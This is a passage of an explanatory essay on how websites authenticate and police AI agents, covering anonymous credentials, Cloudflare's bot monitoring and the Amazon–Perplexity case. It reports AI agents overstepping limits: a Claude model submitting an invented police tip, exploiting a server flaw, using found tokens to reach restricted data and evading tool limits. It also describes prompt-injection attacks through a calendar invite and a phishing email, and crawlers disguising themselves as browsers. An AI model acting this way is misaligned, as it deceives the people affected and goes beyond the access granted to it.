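Agents such as Muse and Dots complicate this further because they run on the operator's machines, not in the user's browser. The operator would probably have to store each user's credentials or act as an anchor itself. Maria could remain anonymous to the airline, but the operator would know where she sent her agent. The airline needs her name for the ticket once she books, so the credential protects her mainly while the agent is searching.

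### Hiding the operator too

Web Bot Auth openly identifies an agent's operator or platform, so websites can easily favour some operators and exclude others. In *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, Rescorla and Barnes (2026) want a bot to be able to show that it meets a standard without revealing which bot it is.

A bot would register with an anchor, which might verify that its operator is a real company or charge $100. The anchor gives the bot an endorsement that works with many moderators. When the bot reaches a new website, it uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that it has a valid endorsement. It also reveals a nullifier that depends on the moderator and the current period, so it can't obtain two credentials from the same moderator in that period. General-purpose proofs of this kind take a lot of computing power, so the bot produces one only to get a credential, then uses the credential for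 its requests because that takes less computation.

The website can limit each bot and set different limits for different anchors. But it can't block a particular bot by name or record what that bot did. A publisher that finds a bot copying its archive could let the bot's allowance run out, but couldn't complain to the operator or refuse that operator's bot next month. A large operator with a good reputation would therefore gain more from signing its requests openly. Anonymous authentication would suit a small company or a researcher that websites might otherwise turn away as unknown.

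This work is at an early stage. The April 2026 version of *Anonymous Bot Authentication* used ARC, but by July Rescorla and Barnes had rebuilt the design on MoLE. They warn that it has had no significant security analysis. They also noticed that one of MoLE's nullifiers appears to leave out the moderator's identity, which could prevent bots from using the same endorsement with several moderators.

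### Lent and sold credentials

Maria could sell her credential to someone who runs abusive bots. The airline wouldn't notice the change of owner, because it can't connect the credential's uses with each other or with her.

ACT also makes such a sale safer for the buyer. Normally, a seller could keep a copy of a token and spend it before the buyer does. ACT lets a client spend zero credits, which produces a new token with the same balance and makes the old one useless. Schlesinger and Katz suggest this as a secure way to transfer a token. A buyer who insists on it before paying can be sure that the seller's copy no longer works.

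Tying the credential to a key in Maria's phone would do more to stop others stealing it than to stop her selling it, since she could leave the phone connected and let the buyer send requests through it. A credential that works for agents is designed to be lent to software, and the cryptography can't distinguish Maria's own agent from a stranger's bot that she has agreed to help.

Rescorla and Barnes point out that two bots that visit different websites can also exceed their limits by trading access. If one needs only news sites and the other needs only shops, each can use the allowance that the other would have left unused.

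The main defence is to make abuse expensive. Suppose someone wants to send 100,000 abusive requests and can make 50 with each endorsement before the moderator stops them. They would need 2,000 endorsements, which cost $200 at 10 cents each. If the moderator stopped them after 10 requests per endorsement, they would need 10,000 endorsements, which cost $1,000. Having to pay $1,000 might deter someone copying cheap product listings, but probably not someone buying concert tickets to resell.

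Unlinkability also protects the seller. The airline's moderator can cut off the credential that the buyer misused, but the shop that endorsed Maria can't trace it to her, so she could sell another endorsement as soon as the shop gives her one. The shop can reduce the problem by giving each customer fewer endorsements, although honest customers would then run out sooner.

### Who may vouch

If many websites demand these credentials, the organisations they trust as anchors will strongly influence who can use the web. A similar concern helped defeat Web Environment Integrity, which Google engineers proposed in 2023. It would have let a website ask a browser for a statement about the visitor's device and software, signed by an attester such as the maker of the operating system. Critics, including Mozilla, feared that websites would use it to exclude modified browsers and less common systems.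 Google abandoned the proposal that November.

The new designs differ because an anchor can vouch for a customer relationship, a membership or a solved puzzle, whatever device the person uses. CBINEWS reports that Google and Mozilla developers did not aim to exclude particular hardware, platforms or browsers in earlier technical discussions. Mozilla opposed the 2023 proposal, so it is also somewhat reassuring that a Mozilla employee is among MoLE's designers.

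Cloudflare acknowledges that the danger remains, because a system that can prove someone solved a CAPTCHA can also prove that they own a recent device or have an Apple or Google account. Its proposed test is whether anyone, anywhere, can build their own device or browser, use any operating system and still get access to the web. Cloudflare writes that "we should stop" if the only workable evidence comes from particular manufacturers. This is a good test, but nothing obliges websites to apply it.

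In Privacy Pass, many attesters may have to agree to share one issuer, but those with strong evidence have little reason to join those with weak evidence. MoLE instead lets each moderator choose its own anchors. The moderator can't tell which anchor a visitor used, so if it accepts both a bank and a public library, it can't treat the library's members worse. It can still leave the library off its list, and if it lists only one anchor, it knows which anchor every visitor used.

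In 2023, Google's engineers suggested that browsers could withhold the signed statement on a small share of visits, so that websites couldn't depend on it. Schlesinger and colleagues similarly recommend that clients sometimes ignore a request for a credential, which would force websites to keep serving visitors without one. This safeguard applies only where the credential is optional, because a website that requires one can still turn everyone else away.

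Protecting privacy may itself favour large anchors. If only 40 people have endorsements from a village library, and a moderator accepts few other anchors, each of them is easier to identify. Schlesinger and colleagues therefore suggest that browser makers could disable an anchor's endorsements until enough people have them. A small anchor might never reach that number, just as a new agent may struggle to generate enough traffic to get onto Cloudflare's lists.

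Large moderators have an advantage too. If an abuser can make 200 requests before a moderator stops them, they could make 200,000 across a thousand websites with separate moderators, but only 200 if those websites shared one. Schlesinger and colleagues list this advantage as a remaining risk of centralisation. Cloudflare already filters traffic for many websites, so it would be an obvious choice of moderator.

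Cloudflare answers that websites already restrict access, and that their other options are worse. They can demand an account, block shared network addresses or collect enough details about each browser to recognise it again. An anonymous credential reveals less than any of these, as long as websites use it instead of them. But Schlesinger and colleagues expect websites to combine the credential with the evidence they already use, and having one doesn't entitle a visitor to enter. The airline could still examine Maria's browser, network address and mouse movements even if she presented a valid credential.

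## Judging good faith by conduct

An airline that accepts Maria's anonymous credential still has good reason to monitor her agent. Every credential records something that happened before the visit: an operator published a key, a user approved a scope, or a shop vouched for a customer. Good faith depends on what the agent does next, which no issuer can certify. Cloudflare compares its verification of bots to a driving licence, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Cloudflare Verified bots face trust scores for ignoring site rules*. A licence shows who someone is and that they passed a test, but not how they will drive afterwards.

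The comparison with drivers overstates what a signed request proves. A driver has at least passed a driving test, but an operator can publish a key for an agent that has never completed a task.

### What a website can observe

Good faith covers several kinds of conduct, and a website can observe some of them much better than others:

| Conduct | What the website can observe | What it can't observe |
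|---|---|---|
| Keeping to the user's grant | Whether a request fits the token or mandate | Whether the user wanted this particular action |
| Obeying the website's stated rules | Requests for pages that robots.txt closes to bots | What the agent does with a page it has fetched |
| Describing itself truthfully | Whether its pace and choice of pages match its description | Who receives the content afterwards |
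| Keeping its load proportionate | Requests a minute and the server time they use | Whether the same user is also sending requests by another route |
| Stopping when refused | What the agent sends after a refusal | Whether it has come back in disguise |

A client's response to a refusal is probably the most informative evidence of good faith. The website chooses when to refuse, has a record of exactly what it sent, and can measure the reaction within seconds. HTTP has a standard reply for this, 429 "Too Many Requests", which can include how long to wait. A client that continues at the same pace has either failed to process the reply or disregarded it.

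Whether operators describe their bots truthfully is harder to check. Cloudflare's *BotBase for Operators* (2026) introduced a way for operators to declare how their bots use content. If an operator declares that its bot only indexes pages for search, a website can count the bot's requests but can't tell from them whether the operator also trains a model on the text.

Visitors can place a disproportionate load on a service even when none of them is at fault. Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for the consultancy Public Digital, mentions a Dutch municipality where objections to property-tax valuations rose by 400% after a company launched an AI service for filing them. Loosemore notes that such cases involve people using AI, not agents working on their own. Someone who files one objection to their own tax bill is hardly abusing the system, so checking each visitor's conduct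 wouldn't detect the problem.

### Instructions planted in a page

Prompt injection can make an authorised agent start working for someone else halfway through a task. The agent's AI model receives both its user's request and the contents of a web page as text, and may treat part of the page as an instruction.

Suppose Maria asks her agent to summarise next week's meetings. A stranger has sent her an invitation whose description asks AI assistants to forward the whole week's schedule. If the agent complies, the calendar service receives a request from a recognised operator, with a valid token, for events within the token's scope. Neither Maria nor the operator has acted in bad faith, but her schedule still goes to a stranger.

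In August 2025, Anthropic began testing a version of Claude that operates the user's Chrome browser and measured how often such attacks succeed. Across 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios, they succeeded 23.6% of the time without safety measures and 11.2% with them. In one successful attack, an email claimed that the user had to delete messages for security reasons, and Claude deleted them without asking. In November 2025, Anthropic reported a rate of about 1% for Claude Opus 4.5 with newer safeguards, against an attacker that could adapt its methods. The two tests differ, so the drop from 11.2% to about 1% doesn't measure progress precisely. Both results are also now old and come from the company that makes the agent.

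Even a low success rate matters when many agents read the same page. If a planted instruction works on one agent in a hundred and 10,000 agents read it, the attacker gains control of about 100, all with valid credentials. The page may also be on a different website from the one that is harmed. For example, hidden text on a travel forum could cause an agent to send a payment request to a bank, which would see no sign of where the agent had been.

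A bank might notice a hijacked agent that did something unusual, such as adding a payee in another country, but it would be much less likely to notice one that paid a familiar seller slightly too much.

### When an agent goes beyond its task

Agents can also do harm without an attacker. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. The model was working on an automated test that involved making up tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. One page described a killing and had a form for tips from the public.

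Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) quotes the message, in which Claude wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene, though the page gave no description of the killer. Claude left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out forms.

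Claude sent a single message, so the load it created was trivial, and the police had invited the public to use the form. It also followed its instructions literally. But it failed on truthfulness because it wrote as a witness, and the police could not have known from the request that no witness existed. According to Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026), a spam filter caught the message before it reached detectives.

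Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it, and told the police on 7 or 8 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". A signature on the request would not have prevented the tip, but it might have shortened the delay. If the message had carried Anthropic's address, the police could have asked the company about it the next morning.

The tip was one of several incidents in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In other cases Claude:

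- ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw;
- used access tokens it had found to reach data behind a restriction or a fee;
- got around the limits of its own page-fetching tool with link-shortening services.

A website can't treat a valid token as proof of permission. Bot Mutiny describes how Claude Mythos 5 found working tokens in the settings behind a local government's property map and used them to query the server directly. Another time, while helping an Anthropic researcher with statistics, it took a token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the database without paying. The servers were set up to accept these tokens, but nobody had given them to Claude for that purpose.

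Anthropic attributes most of the incidents to "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it works around the restriction. People generally want some persistence from an agent. A traveller would be annoyed if an agent gave up because one airline's page failed to load. But software can have trouble telling a fault from a refusal, and an agent with a strong tendency to finish its task will treat too many refusals as faults.

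Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. The incidents arose in its own tests and internal work, and the report doesn't include how many tasks went normally, so the incidents can't show how often a customer's agent would do the same. They do show that a developer's own instructions can leave gaps. Anthropic says its new monitoring tools blocked every case it described, but this is a weak test because the company already had those cases when it built the tools. It has also cut its internal evaluations off from the live internet until it confirms the monitoring works.

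### Reviewing bots after approval

On 16 October 2026, Cloudflare's *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026) announced a system that keeps assessing bots after they have joined its verified list. The system measures whether a bot avoids the pages that a website's robots.txt file disallows, and how it responds to a 429 reply. According to AiSeek's *Cloudflare adds ongoing behavior checks to Verified Bot status* (2026), the system records whether the bot slows down, pauses or continues at the same rate after that reply.

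Cloudflare assigns each bot a "trust band", a range that reflects how consistently it has respected websites' preferences. A bot that keeps ignoring them drops to a lower band. Cloudflare plans to publish the bands on its Radar dashboard and later to let each customer decide how far a bot may fall before the customer treats its traffic differently. Rijo reports that the system already runs inside the company, but that Cloudflare has given no date for making it available to customers.

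The exact trigger for a penalty is unclear. AiSeek notes that Cloudflare has given no observation period and no numerical range for the bands, and Cloudflare does not appear to have published an error rate. Errors are quite possible. The robots.txt standard allows a crawler to rely on a saved copy of the file for about a day, so a well-behaved bot may fetch a page that its owner closed to crawlers an hour ago. A bot that runs on many machines may also have dozens of requests in transit when the first 429 response arrives. A fair system must allow for both cases, which is a good reason to judge a bot over weeks instead of by one incident.

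Good faith is harder to judge when one operator runs agents for many users. Suppose an operator runs 200 browsers for 200 users, and one of them receives a 429 (Too Many Requests) reply. If the other 199 carry on, the website may conclude that the operator ignored the reply, while the operator may reasonably think it concerned only one user. The HTTP standard lets each website decide whose requests to count together, and the website doesn't have to explain its choice in the reply.

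In 2025 Cloudflare removed the AI search company Perplexity from its verified list over the company's conduct. It said crawlers should be transparent, serve a clear purpose and follow website directives. It accused Perplexity of visiting websites that had opted out, and of presenting itself as an ordinary Chrome browser when those sites blocked its declared crawler. Perplexity disputed this account.

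Losing verified status could seriously harm an operator, since The Next Web reports that more than 20% of web domains are behind Cloudflare. But the review applies only to bots that declare themselves. An operator that expects a low band may prefer to have its agent pass as a person's browser, as Cloudflare says Perplexity's crawler did. The penalty then works only if websites can recognise the disguise.

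### Watching the whole visit

Cloudflare's tool for that purpose is Precursor, which it began offering to all customers on 13 July 2026. A CAPTCHA checks a visitor once, whereas Precursor adds a script to a website's pages that records how the visitor moves the pointer, scrolls, types and uses the clipboard, and how long each page stays visible. Cloudflare says the script records the rhythm of typing but not which keys are pressed.

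Cloudflare's servers then look for contradictions, such as pointer movement while the page was hidden or typing when no text field was selected (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The evidence adds to the visitor's running score, which carries over from page to page. Under older checks, software could erase a suspicious record by reloading the page, but Precursor keeps the score after a reload.

The consequences depend on the website's settings. In the "armed" mode that Cloudflare's *Precursor* describes, each result can update a cookie that records whether the visitor has passed Cloudflare's checks. According to Cloudflare's *Precursor introduces session-based bot detection* (2026), the system can check this clearance again as behaviour changes. A visitor who passed a test on arrival may therefore face another at the checkout.

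Lee and Elmore write that suspicious behaviour often begins in the middle of a visit, where a check at the start would miss it. They report 206 million Precursor evaluations in one 24-hour period across 73,438 "zones" (roughly, websites). These figures show how widely websites use Precursor, but not how often it is right. If one evaluation in 1,000 were wrong, Precursor would make 206,000 mistakes a day, though several could affect the same visitor. Without error rates for people and for software, website owners have to trust that it is accurate.

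### The human test again

Precursor's main signal is whether a visitor behaves like a person. Cloudflare's *Introducing Precursor* argues that "consistent human behavior over time" is still difficult for software to imitate. Developers can add random variation to a pointer's path, but human errors follow a different pattern. The argument is plausible, given how poorly AI models did when Song and colleagues also judged their clicks and drags.

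However, this has the same weakness as a CAPTCHA when a site uses it to decide whom to serve. Precursor would rate a ticket tout working by hand as more human than an agent buying one ticket for one fan. Pointer movements don't show whether a visitor is telling the truth or acting within its authorisation.

Lee and Elmore say that one-off tests measure risk, while Precursor measures trust because it considers the whole visit. But they also say that trust comes from a reputation that someone builds up over time. An hour of pointer movements is a longer record than one click on a box, but it still mostly shows whether the visitor is human.

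Precursor can be useful if a website treats automation as one fact about a visit rather than as proof of bad faith. Lee and Elmore have seen visits that switch from a person to an agent and back, as when someone chooses a coat and leaves an assistant to pay for it. A shop could respond to the switch by asking the account's owner to confirm the purchase. Blocking the visit would lose the sale, and Lee and Elmore warn against blocking activity that the website wants.

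The other responses they describe would make mistakes more serious. Cloudflare planned to introduce them towards the end of 2026:

- **Random replies** block, challenge or admit a suspected bot unpredictably, so that its developer can't work out the rules.
- **Poisoned pages** show it false information, such as invented prices or stock.
- **Queues** slow down welcome agents without refusing them.

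Queues are a sensible way to manage load. Poisoned pages could do harm if a shop mistook a customer's agent for a hostile scraper, because the agent would report a false price to its user. The website would then be the one acting without good faith. Random replies also make it harder to judge whether an agent stops when refused. If a request fails twice and then succeeds, an honest agent has good reason to think the website is faulty and to keep trying. Cloudflare intends to treat hostile and harmless bots differently, so the harm depends on how well it can tell them apart.

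Monitoring pointer movements and typing also affects everyone who isn't using an agent. Cloudflare says it doesn't link the data to people's identities or build lasting profiles of them. In *Cloudflare Precursor Watches Your Mouse and Keyboard*, BrianFagioli still sees a privacy problem in software that monitors how people move and type throughout a visit. People who navigate by keyboard or voice may also produce unusual patterns, and the website would need something other than pointer data to recognise that they navigate this way.

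### Agents in the user's own browser

Some agents work inside the user's own browser or phone. Loosemore points out that a service may then receive the same cookies, account details and device signals as it would from the user. If Maria has logged in to her airline and asks such an agent to change her seat, the airline sees her account on her laptop. The request carries no signature naming the operator and no token limiting what the agent may do.

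An agent of this kind isn't necessarily hiding anything, because the browser has no standard way to tell the website that software has taken over the pointer. Precursor might detect the change, but as Loosemore writes, detecting automation can't "reliably establish delegated authority". Maria may have asked the agent to change the seat, or a malicious browser extension may be doing it. An agent that uses functions inside an app may not move a pointer at all.

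Loosemore advises services to treat a logged-in session as evidence that someone controls the account, not as proof that a person performed the action. The distinction has large effects because many websites let anyone who is logged in change the delivery address, close the account or spend whatever the stored card allows.

The briefing covers two possible futures, a cooperative one in which agents identify themselves and services check their signatures and permissions, and another in which many agents look just like customers. A diagram in the briefing sums up the first check as "No signature, no entry", which makes sense only for a channel reserved for agents. On a public website, the same rule would turn away nearly everyone, because people's browsers don't sign requests. Applying the rule only to suspected agents would give operators a reason to move their agents into users' browsers.

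### Limits on the action

A website can limit what a click does even if it can't tell who is clicking. For actions with serious consequences, Loosemore recommends a spending cap, a fresh request for confirmation, a receipt and a way to undo the action. These limits apply equally to Maria, to her agent and to someone who has stolen her session.

| Limit | How an airline might use it | What it helps with | What it leaves |
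|---|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | No account spends over €500 a day without a further check | A hijacked agent that keeps buying | One unwanted ticket for €280 |
| Fresh confirmation | The traveller approves the flight and date on their phone | An agent that chose the wrong Friday | Approvals that nobody reads |
| Receipt | The airline sends the details to the traveller at once | Mistakes that would otherwise surface on the day of travel | Anything the traveller can no longer reverse |
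| Undo | The traveller can cancel free of charge for an hour | Mistakes the traveller notices quickly | People who hold seats and release them |

Confirmation works only if the agent can't give it. If the airline shows an "Are you sure?" button on the page, an agent that controls the browser can click it. A code sent by email is little better when the agent also reads the user's email, as many people allow Muse to do. The airline needs something outside the agent's control, such as a prompt on the traveller's phone that requires a fingerprint. An agent on the phone might be able to read the prompt, but it can't provide the fingerprint.

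The same applies to receipts. A traveller who has an agent sort their inbox may never see a receipt showing that the agent bought the wrong ticket. For large purchases, the airline could also send the receipt to the traveller's phone.

Every limit also inconveniences honest customers. A cap of 500 euros a day will stop a family of four from booking a holiday until somebody confirms it. If the airline asks travellers to approve every seat change, they will start approving without looking. It makes more sense to set limits by how much harm an action could do and how hard it would be to reverse. An agent could search for fares freely, reserve a seat that lapses after an hour, and need the traveller's approval only to pay.

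One drawback of easy reversal is that agents can use it far more often than people can. The three people in the earlier example who reserved seats and never paid were, in effect, undoing their bookings for free. The airline could allow each account one unpaid reservation at a time. That wouldn't affect most travellers, and it would stop an account from blocking half a plane, whether a person or a program was operating it.

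A calendar service can probably be more lenient, because deleting an event usually does other people little harm if it is soon restored. If the service keeps deleted events for thirty days and notifies the owner of each deletion, Maria can restore the board meeting that her agent removed by mistake, without evidence of what she meant when she approved "write calendar". Being able to undo the deletion protects her better here than a more elaborate token would.

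Some services have nothing to cap or reverse. Loosemore thinks early payment schemes show that such limits can work, but doesn't know whether they will work for benefits, health, housing or complaints. A benefits claim has no price limit that would catch a wrong answer about someone's income, and the claimant may discover the error only when the payments stop. A murder tip line is an even harder case, because if the Philadelphia police required every sender to confirm a tip on their phone, they would keep out some frightened witnesses who won't leave a number as well as tips invented by software. They are probably better off accepting false tips and filtering them out afterwards.

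### Intent, identity and reputation

In *Intent, Not Identity*, Reyzelman (2026) objects that the web is building an identity layer for agents that shows who is requesting access but not whether to grant it. The incidents above support this, because Anthropic is easy to identify and its models still used tokens that nobody had meant them to have.

A website can't observe intent, though. It can ask an agent to state its purpose, but a dishonest agent will lie, and a prompt injection can change an honest agent's purpose after it answers. Good intentions don't guarantee harmless results either. Anthropic thinks Claude was only producing example content when it wrote the false tip, without trying to mislead anyone, but the police still received a message from a made-up witness.

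Websites therefore have to rely on conduct, which is much more informative when they can connect one visit with the next. Lee and Elmore give the example of someone repeatedly ringing a doorbell late at night, which is alarming until the householder looks at the camera and recognises their best friend. The friend's record of good behaviour reassures the householder only because they can tell who is at the door.

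Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose one operator in ten is careless. Careless operators ignore a 429 half the time, and careful ones appear to ignore it one time in twenty because of requests already on their way. An ignored 429 is then ten times as likely to come from a careless operator, so each one multiplies the odds of carelessness by ten:

odds after *n* ignored replies = (1/9) × 10ⁿ

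| Ignored replies from the same operator | Chance that the operator is careless |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 53% |
| 2 | 92% |
| 3 | 99% |

The calculation optimistically assumes that the incidents are independent, but one fault in an operator's software could cause all three. Still, a website that can't connect the incidents can't exceed 53% confidence. It must either block visitors at little better than even odds or let the careless operator continue.

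The main reply to Reyzelman is that a reputation needs a stable identity to attach to. Cloudflare makes a similar complaint about the users hidden behind a shared agent. The identity doesn't have to be a name. An operator's signing address can carry a record, and a credit token can carry the consequences of past conduct while keeping its holder anonymous.

Reputation is also less reliable for agents than for people. A driver with twenty safe years will probably drive safely tomorrow, but an operator can replace the model behind an agent overnight and keep the same name, key and trust band. The new model may respond to refusals quite differently, and site owners will find out only from its behaviour. Until they do, spending caps and a way to undo mistakes protect them better than the old model's good record.

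## When the user agrees and the website refuses

On the evening of Sunday 20 September 2026, Amazon began blocking Muse from its store. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that customers who had asked Muse to shop for them saw a message that "an unauthorized AI agent" was violating Amazon's Conditions of Use. Amazon had not authorised Muse, although these customers had.

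### Two kinds of permission

An agent on someone else's website needs permission from two parties. The user decides whether the agent may act for them, and the website decides whether the agent may use the site. Either can agree without the other:

| | The website admits the agent | The website refuses the agent |
|---|---|---|
| **The user has agreed** | Maria sends an agent to buy shoes from a shop that welcomes agents | Maria sends Muse to buy shoes on Amazon |
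| **The user has not agreed** | Hidden text on a page makes Maria's agent buy a second pair from the same shop | A thief's program tries Maria's stolen password at a bank that bars software |

An OAuth grant usually involves permission from both the user and the service. The calendar company registers an agent before Maria can approve it, so the company can turn away agents it doesn't want. A website built for people has no such step. Once Maria has logged in, an agent in her browser can use her account even if the website never decided to admit agents.

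Signatures, tokens and mandates can show a website who sent an agent and what the user allowed, but the website may accept this evidence and still refuse the agent. Amazon has been testing in court since 2025 whether a website may legally enforce such a refusal.

### Amazon's suit over Comet

Perplexity, the AI search company, makes a browser called Comet with an optional assistant. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a law firm's summary of the case, describes how the assistant shops on Amazon. When a user asks for a product, the assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions on where to go next. The browser on the user's computer then sends the requests to Amazon.

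Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed in the store. In a letter of 31 October, Amazon (2025) complained that it had repeatedly asked Perplexity to identify Comet and that Perplexity had refused. Perplexity could have given the assistant its own browser name, but Amazon could then have recognised and blocked it.

Amazon sued Perplexity in a federal court in California on 4 November 2025. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports that Amazon accused Comet of disguising itself as Google Chrome while it entered customers' private accounts and made purchases. Amazon relied on two laws against unauthorised computer access. The federal one, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, carries criminal penalties and lets victims sue. California's equivalent is broader and covers anyone who causes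 the access.

On 9 March 2026 the court granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. It barred Perplexity's agents from the protected areas of Amazon's store, as Law360's *Judge Enjoins Perplexity AI From Accessing Protected Areas Of Amazon.com* (2026) reports. According to FindLaw, the court accepted that Comet entered accounts with the users' permission, but held that it also needed Amazon's permission.

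Perplexity appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, and the injunction was on hold by 2 April. Perplexity's main argument was that "the only relevant access to Amazon's servers was by users of the Comet browser" (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

Much of the argument was about which analogy fitted. Amazon had called Comet's conduct a trespass that "involves code rather than a lockpick", according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025). At the appeal hearing in June, Stockopedia reports, Judge Eric Tung suggested another analogy, in which the user gives Perplexity a key and Perplexity goes in. Unlike a lockpick, a key implies that the user has given permission, and the court must decide whether that is enough.

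### The appeal ruling

On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction because Amazon was unlikely to win under either law. It used neither the lockpick nor the key. Its reasoning on the CFAA went roughly like this:

1. The law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, and "whoever" means a person or an organisation.
2. Comet's assistant is "a tool, not a person", so it can't be the one that accesses Amazon.
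3. Perplexity's servers never communicated with Amazon's. Only the user's browser did.
4. The user, not Perplexity, therefore accessed Amazon's computers.

The court also applied the rule of lenity, under which judges read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour. If using an assistant without a shop's approval counted as unauthorised access, ordinary customers might be committing a crime.

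An earlier Ninth Circuit decision, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, seemed to favour Amazon. The court held a company liable for causing messages to be sent on Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. But the court mostly considered whether the company was authorised, and assumed that the company itself accessed Facebook's servers. The judges in Perplexity's case rejected that assumption.

Amazon asked for a rehearing on 18 August, according to FindLaw. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place on 10 September. The case went back to the district court, where on 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law. No later ruling appears to have been reported by early December 2026, so neither side has won the case itself.

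### What the courts have not decided

The appeal ruling did not settle whether an agent has to identify itself. If Perplexity never accessed Amazon's computers, it could not have accessed them without authorisation, even though it refused to identify Comet. The ruling therefore gives operators neither a general right to disguise an agent nor a duty to declare one.

It may not protect agents that run on an operator's machines either. Ropes & Gray warns that the result could differ if an operator's servers contact the website directly, as they do when an agent works in a remote browser. Muse works this way, so Meta would find it harder to argue that only its users access Amazon, though it could still try. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) was published with comments on the ruling by the law professor Eric Goldman, who recalls a copyright case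 about a remote video-recording service. The court held that the customers made the recordings because they pressed the button, even though the company owned the machines.

The ruling complicates verification. It gives the most protection to agents inside the user's own browser, which are the hardest for a website to distinguish from the user. An operator that wants to reduce its legal risk therefore has a reason to build agents that run there.

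The factual record may also change. Constantin reports that Amazon's amended complaint includes an accusation that Perplexity told the appeals court something contradicted by evidence from its own servers. If Amazon could show that Perplexity's servers contacted its store, the third step of the court's reasoning would fail.

Contract law may be Amazon's better route. The Ninth Circuit wrote in a footnote that its decision doesn't stop Amazon from regulating access through its terms of service. LinkedIn had more success with contract law against the data company hiQ. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit ruled for hiQ, holding that copying public LinkedIn profiles didn't count as access "without authorization". The district court then found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by copying profiles and using fake ones. The case ended that December with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction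 against hiQ.

Amazon's customers agreed to its Conditions of Use, but to use those conditions against Perplexity, Amazon would probably have to show that Perplexity had agreed to them too, or was responsible for leading customers to break them. Amazon could act against the customers instead, for example by closing their accounts, but few shops want to punish customers for using an agent to buy things.

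### The user's case

The argument for allowing Maria's agent is that if she may use the shop's website, she may choose the software she uses to do it. Customers don't ask a shop for permission to use a particular browser, and browsers already block pop-ups and fill in addresses for them. A blind customer's screen reader turns the whole page into speech. An agent does more than a screen reader, but it still does what Maria asks.

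EFF, the digital-rights group that also criticised Google's phone check, made this argument in the Perplexity case, and the Ninth Circuit praised EFF's account of the technology. EFF also advises people who write software for using websites in new ways, and says that even those who only make tools for others often worry about prosecution under the CFAA.

The argument is strongest where the website stands to gain by keeping the agent out. Suppose a kettle costs €40 at the shop where Maria usually buys and €34 elsewhere. An agent could check twenty shops in the time she takes to check two. If her usual shop refuses agents, she has to look up its price herself, and many people wouldn't bother for €6. A small shop that refused agents would mostly lose customers to its competitors, but one with a large market share could make agents less useful everywhere.

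Amazon told Business Insider that agents bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages and show people products without regard to their history. Amazon presents this as a loss to customers, and it may be, but customers who send an agent have chosen to do without those pages. Perplexity has complained about the "pervasive advertising" that Amazon shows customers. The appeals court gave some weight to shoppers' interests, writing that an injunction "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

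A rule that only the website's permission counts would also affect people who study websites, because a website would have an obvious motive to refuse them. The Knight First Amendment Institute told the court that journalists and researchers use automated tools to investigate online platforms, often through accounts that users have volunteered.

The comparison with a screen reader has limits, though, because a screen reader doesn't normally send pictures of a customer's account to another company or decide what to buy. Amazon's letter cites security tests in which Comet read an obvious phishing email, visited the fraudulent site and asked the user for their bank login. Maria may be willing to take that risk, but a shop or bank may have to deal with any resulting fraud.

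### The website's case

The website's owner pays for the servers and set them up for human visitors. Cloudflare points out in its November position paper, which Rijo quotes, that agents "put up with friction no person would". If 10,000 customers each ask an agent to reload the page of a sold-out console every minute for eight hours, the shop receives 4.8 million requests, and those customers may buy nothing.

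Publishers lose advertising views when agents read their pages, and shops have to handle disputes over agents' mistakes. A user's permission doesn't resolve these problems, because they fall on the website rather than the user.

Amazon argues that agents such as Muse have the same obligations as food delivery apps, which restaurants can refuse to appear in. Its spokesperson Lara Hendrickson told Bloomberg that services which buy from other businesses for customers should "operate openly" and respect a business's decision not to take part.

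The comparison to a delivery app fits some uses of an agent better than others. It would fit well if Meta promoted Amazon's products inside Muse and took a share of each sale. But if Maria tells Muse to reorder the same coffee from her own Amazon account, Muse is acting more like a friend who picks up her dinner, and restaurants don't usually ask who the friend is.

Amazon's narrower complaints were that Meta had never told it Muse would access the store, that Muse didn't identify itself while browsing, and that Muse appeared to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had said at the launch that Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods" because they go into secure storage that the agent can use without seeing them. That addresses part of the complaint about login details but not the one about identification.

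Asking an agent to identify itself is the most reasonable of the websites' demands. It is easy for an honest operator to do, and it lets the website limit an agent's requests or stop one that malfunctions. But Amazon had already told Perplexity to stay out, so Comet would have been blocked if it had identified itself. Perplexity's refusal is therefore weak evidence of how operators would respond to a website that admits agents once they identify themselves.

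Goldman sees problems with siding firmly with either party. Server owners need to be able to refuse visitors to fend off attacks, but they will also claim more power than they need. If the law enforced every refusal, people would have to check the terms of each website before sending an agent there, and could end up in serious legal trouble by accident.

A website's reason for refusing an agent should matter, even if contract law may not require it to give one. A website concerned about load can limit requests and still let customers use agents, and one that loses advertising revenue could charge a fee. Neither measure would satisfy a shop whose real objection is that agents make prices easier to compare, and this reason for refusing has the weakest claim to legal support.

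### What websites do now

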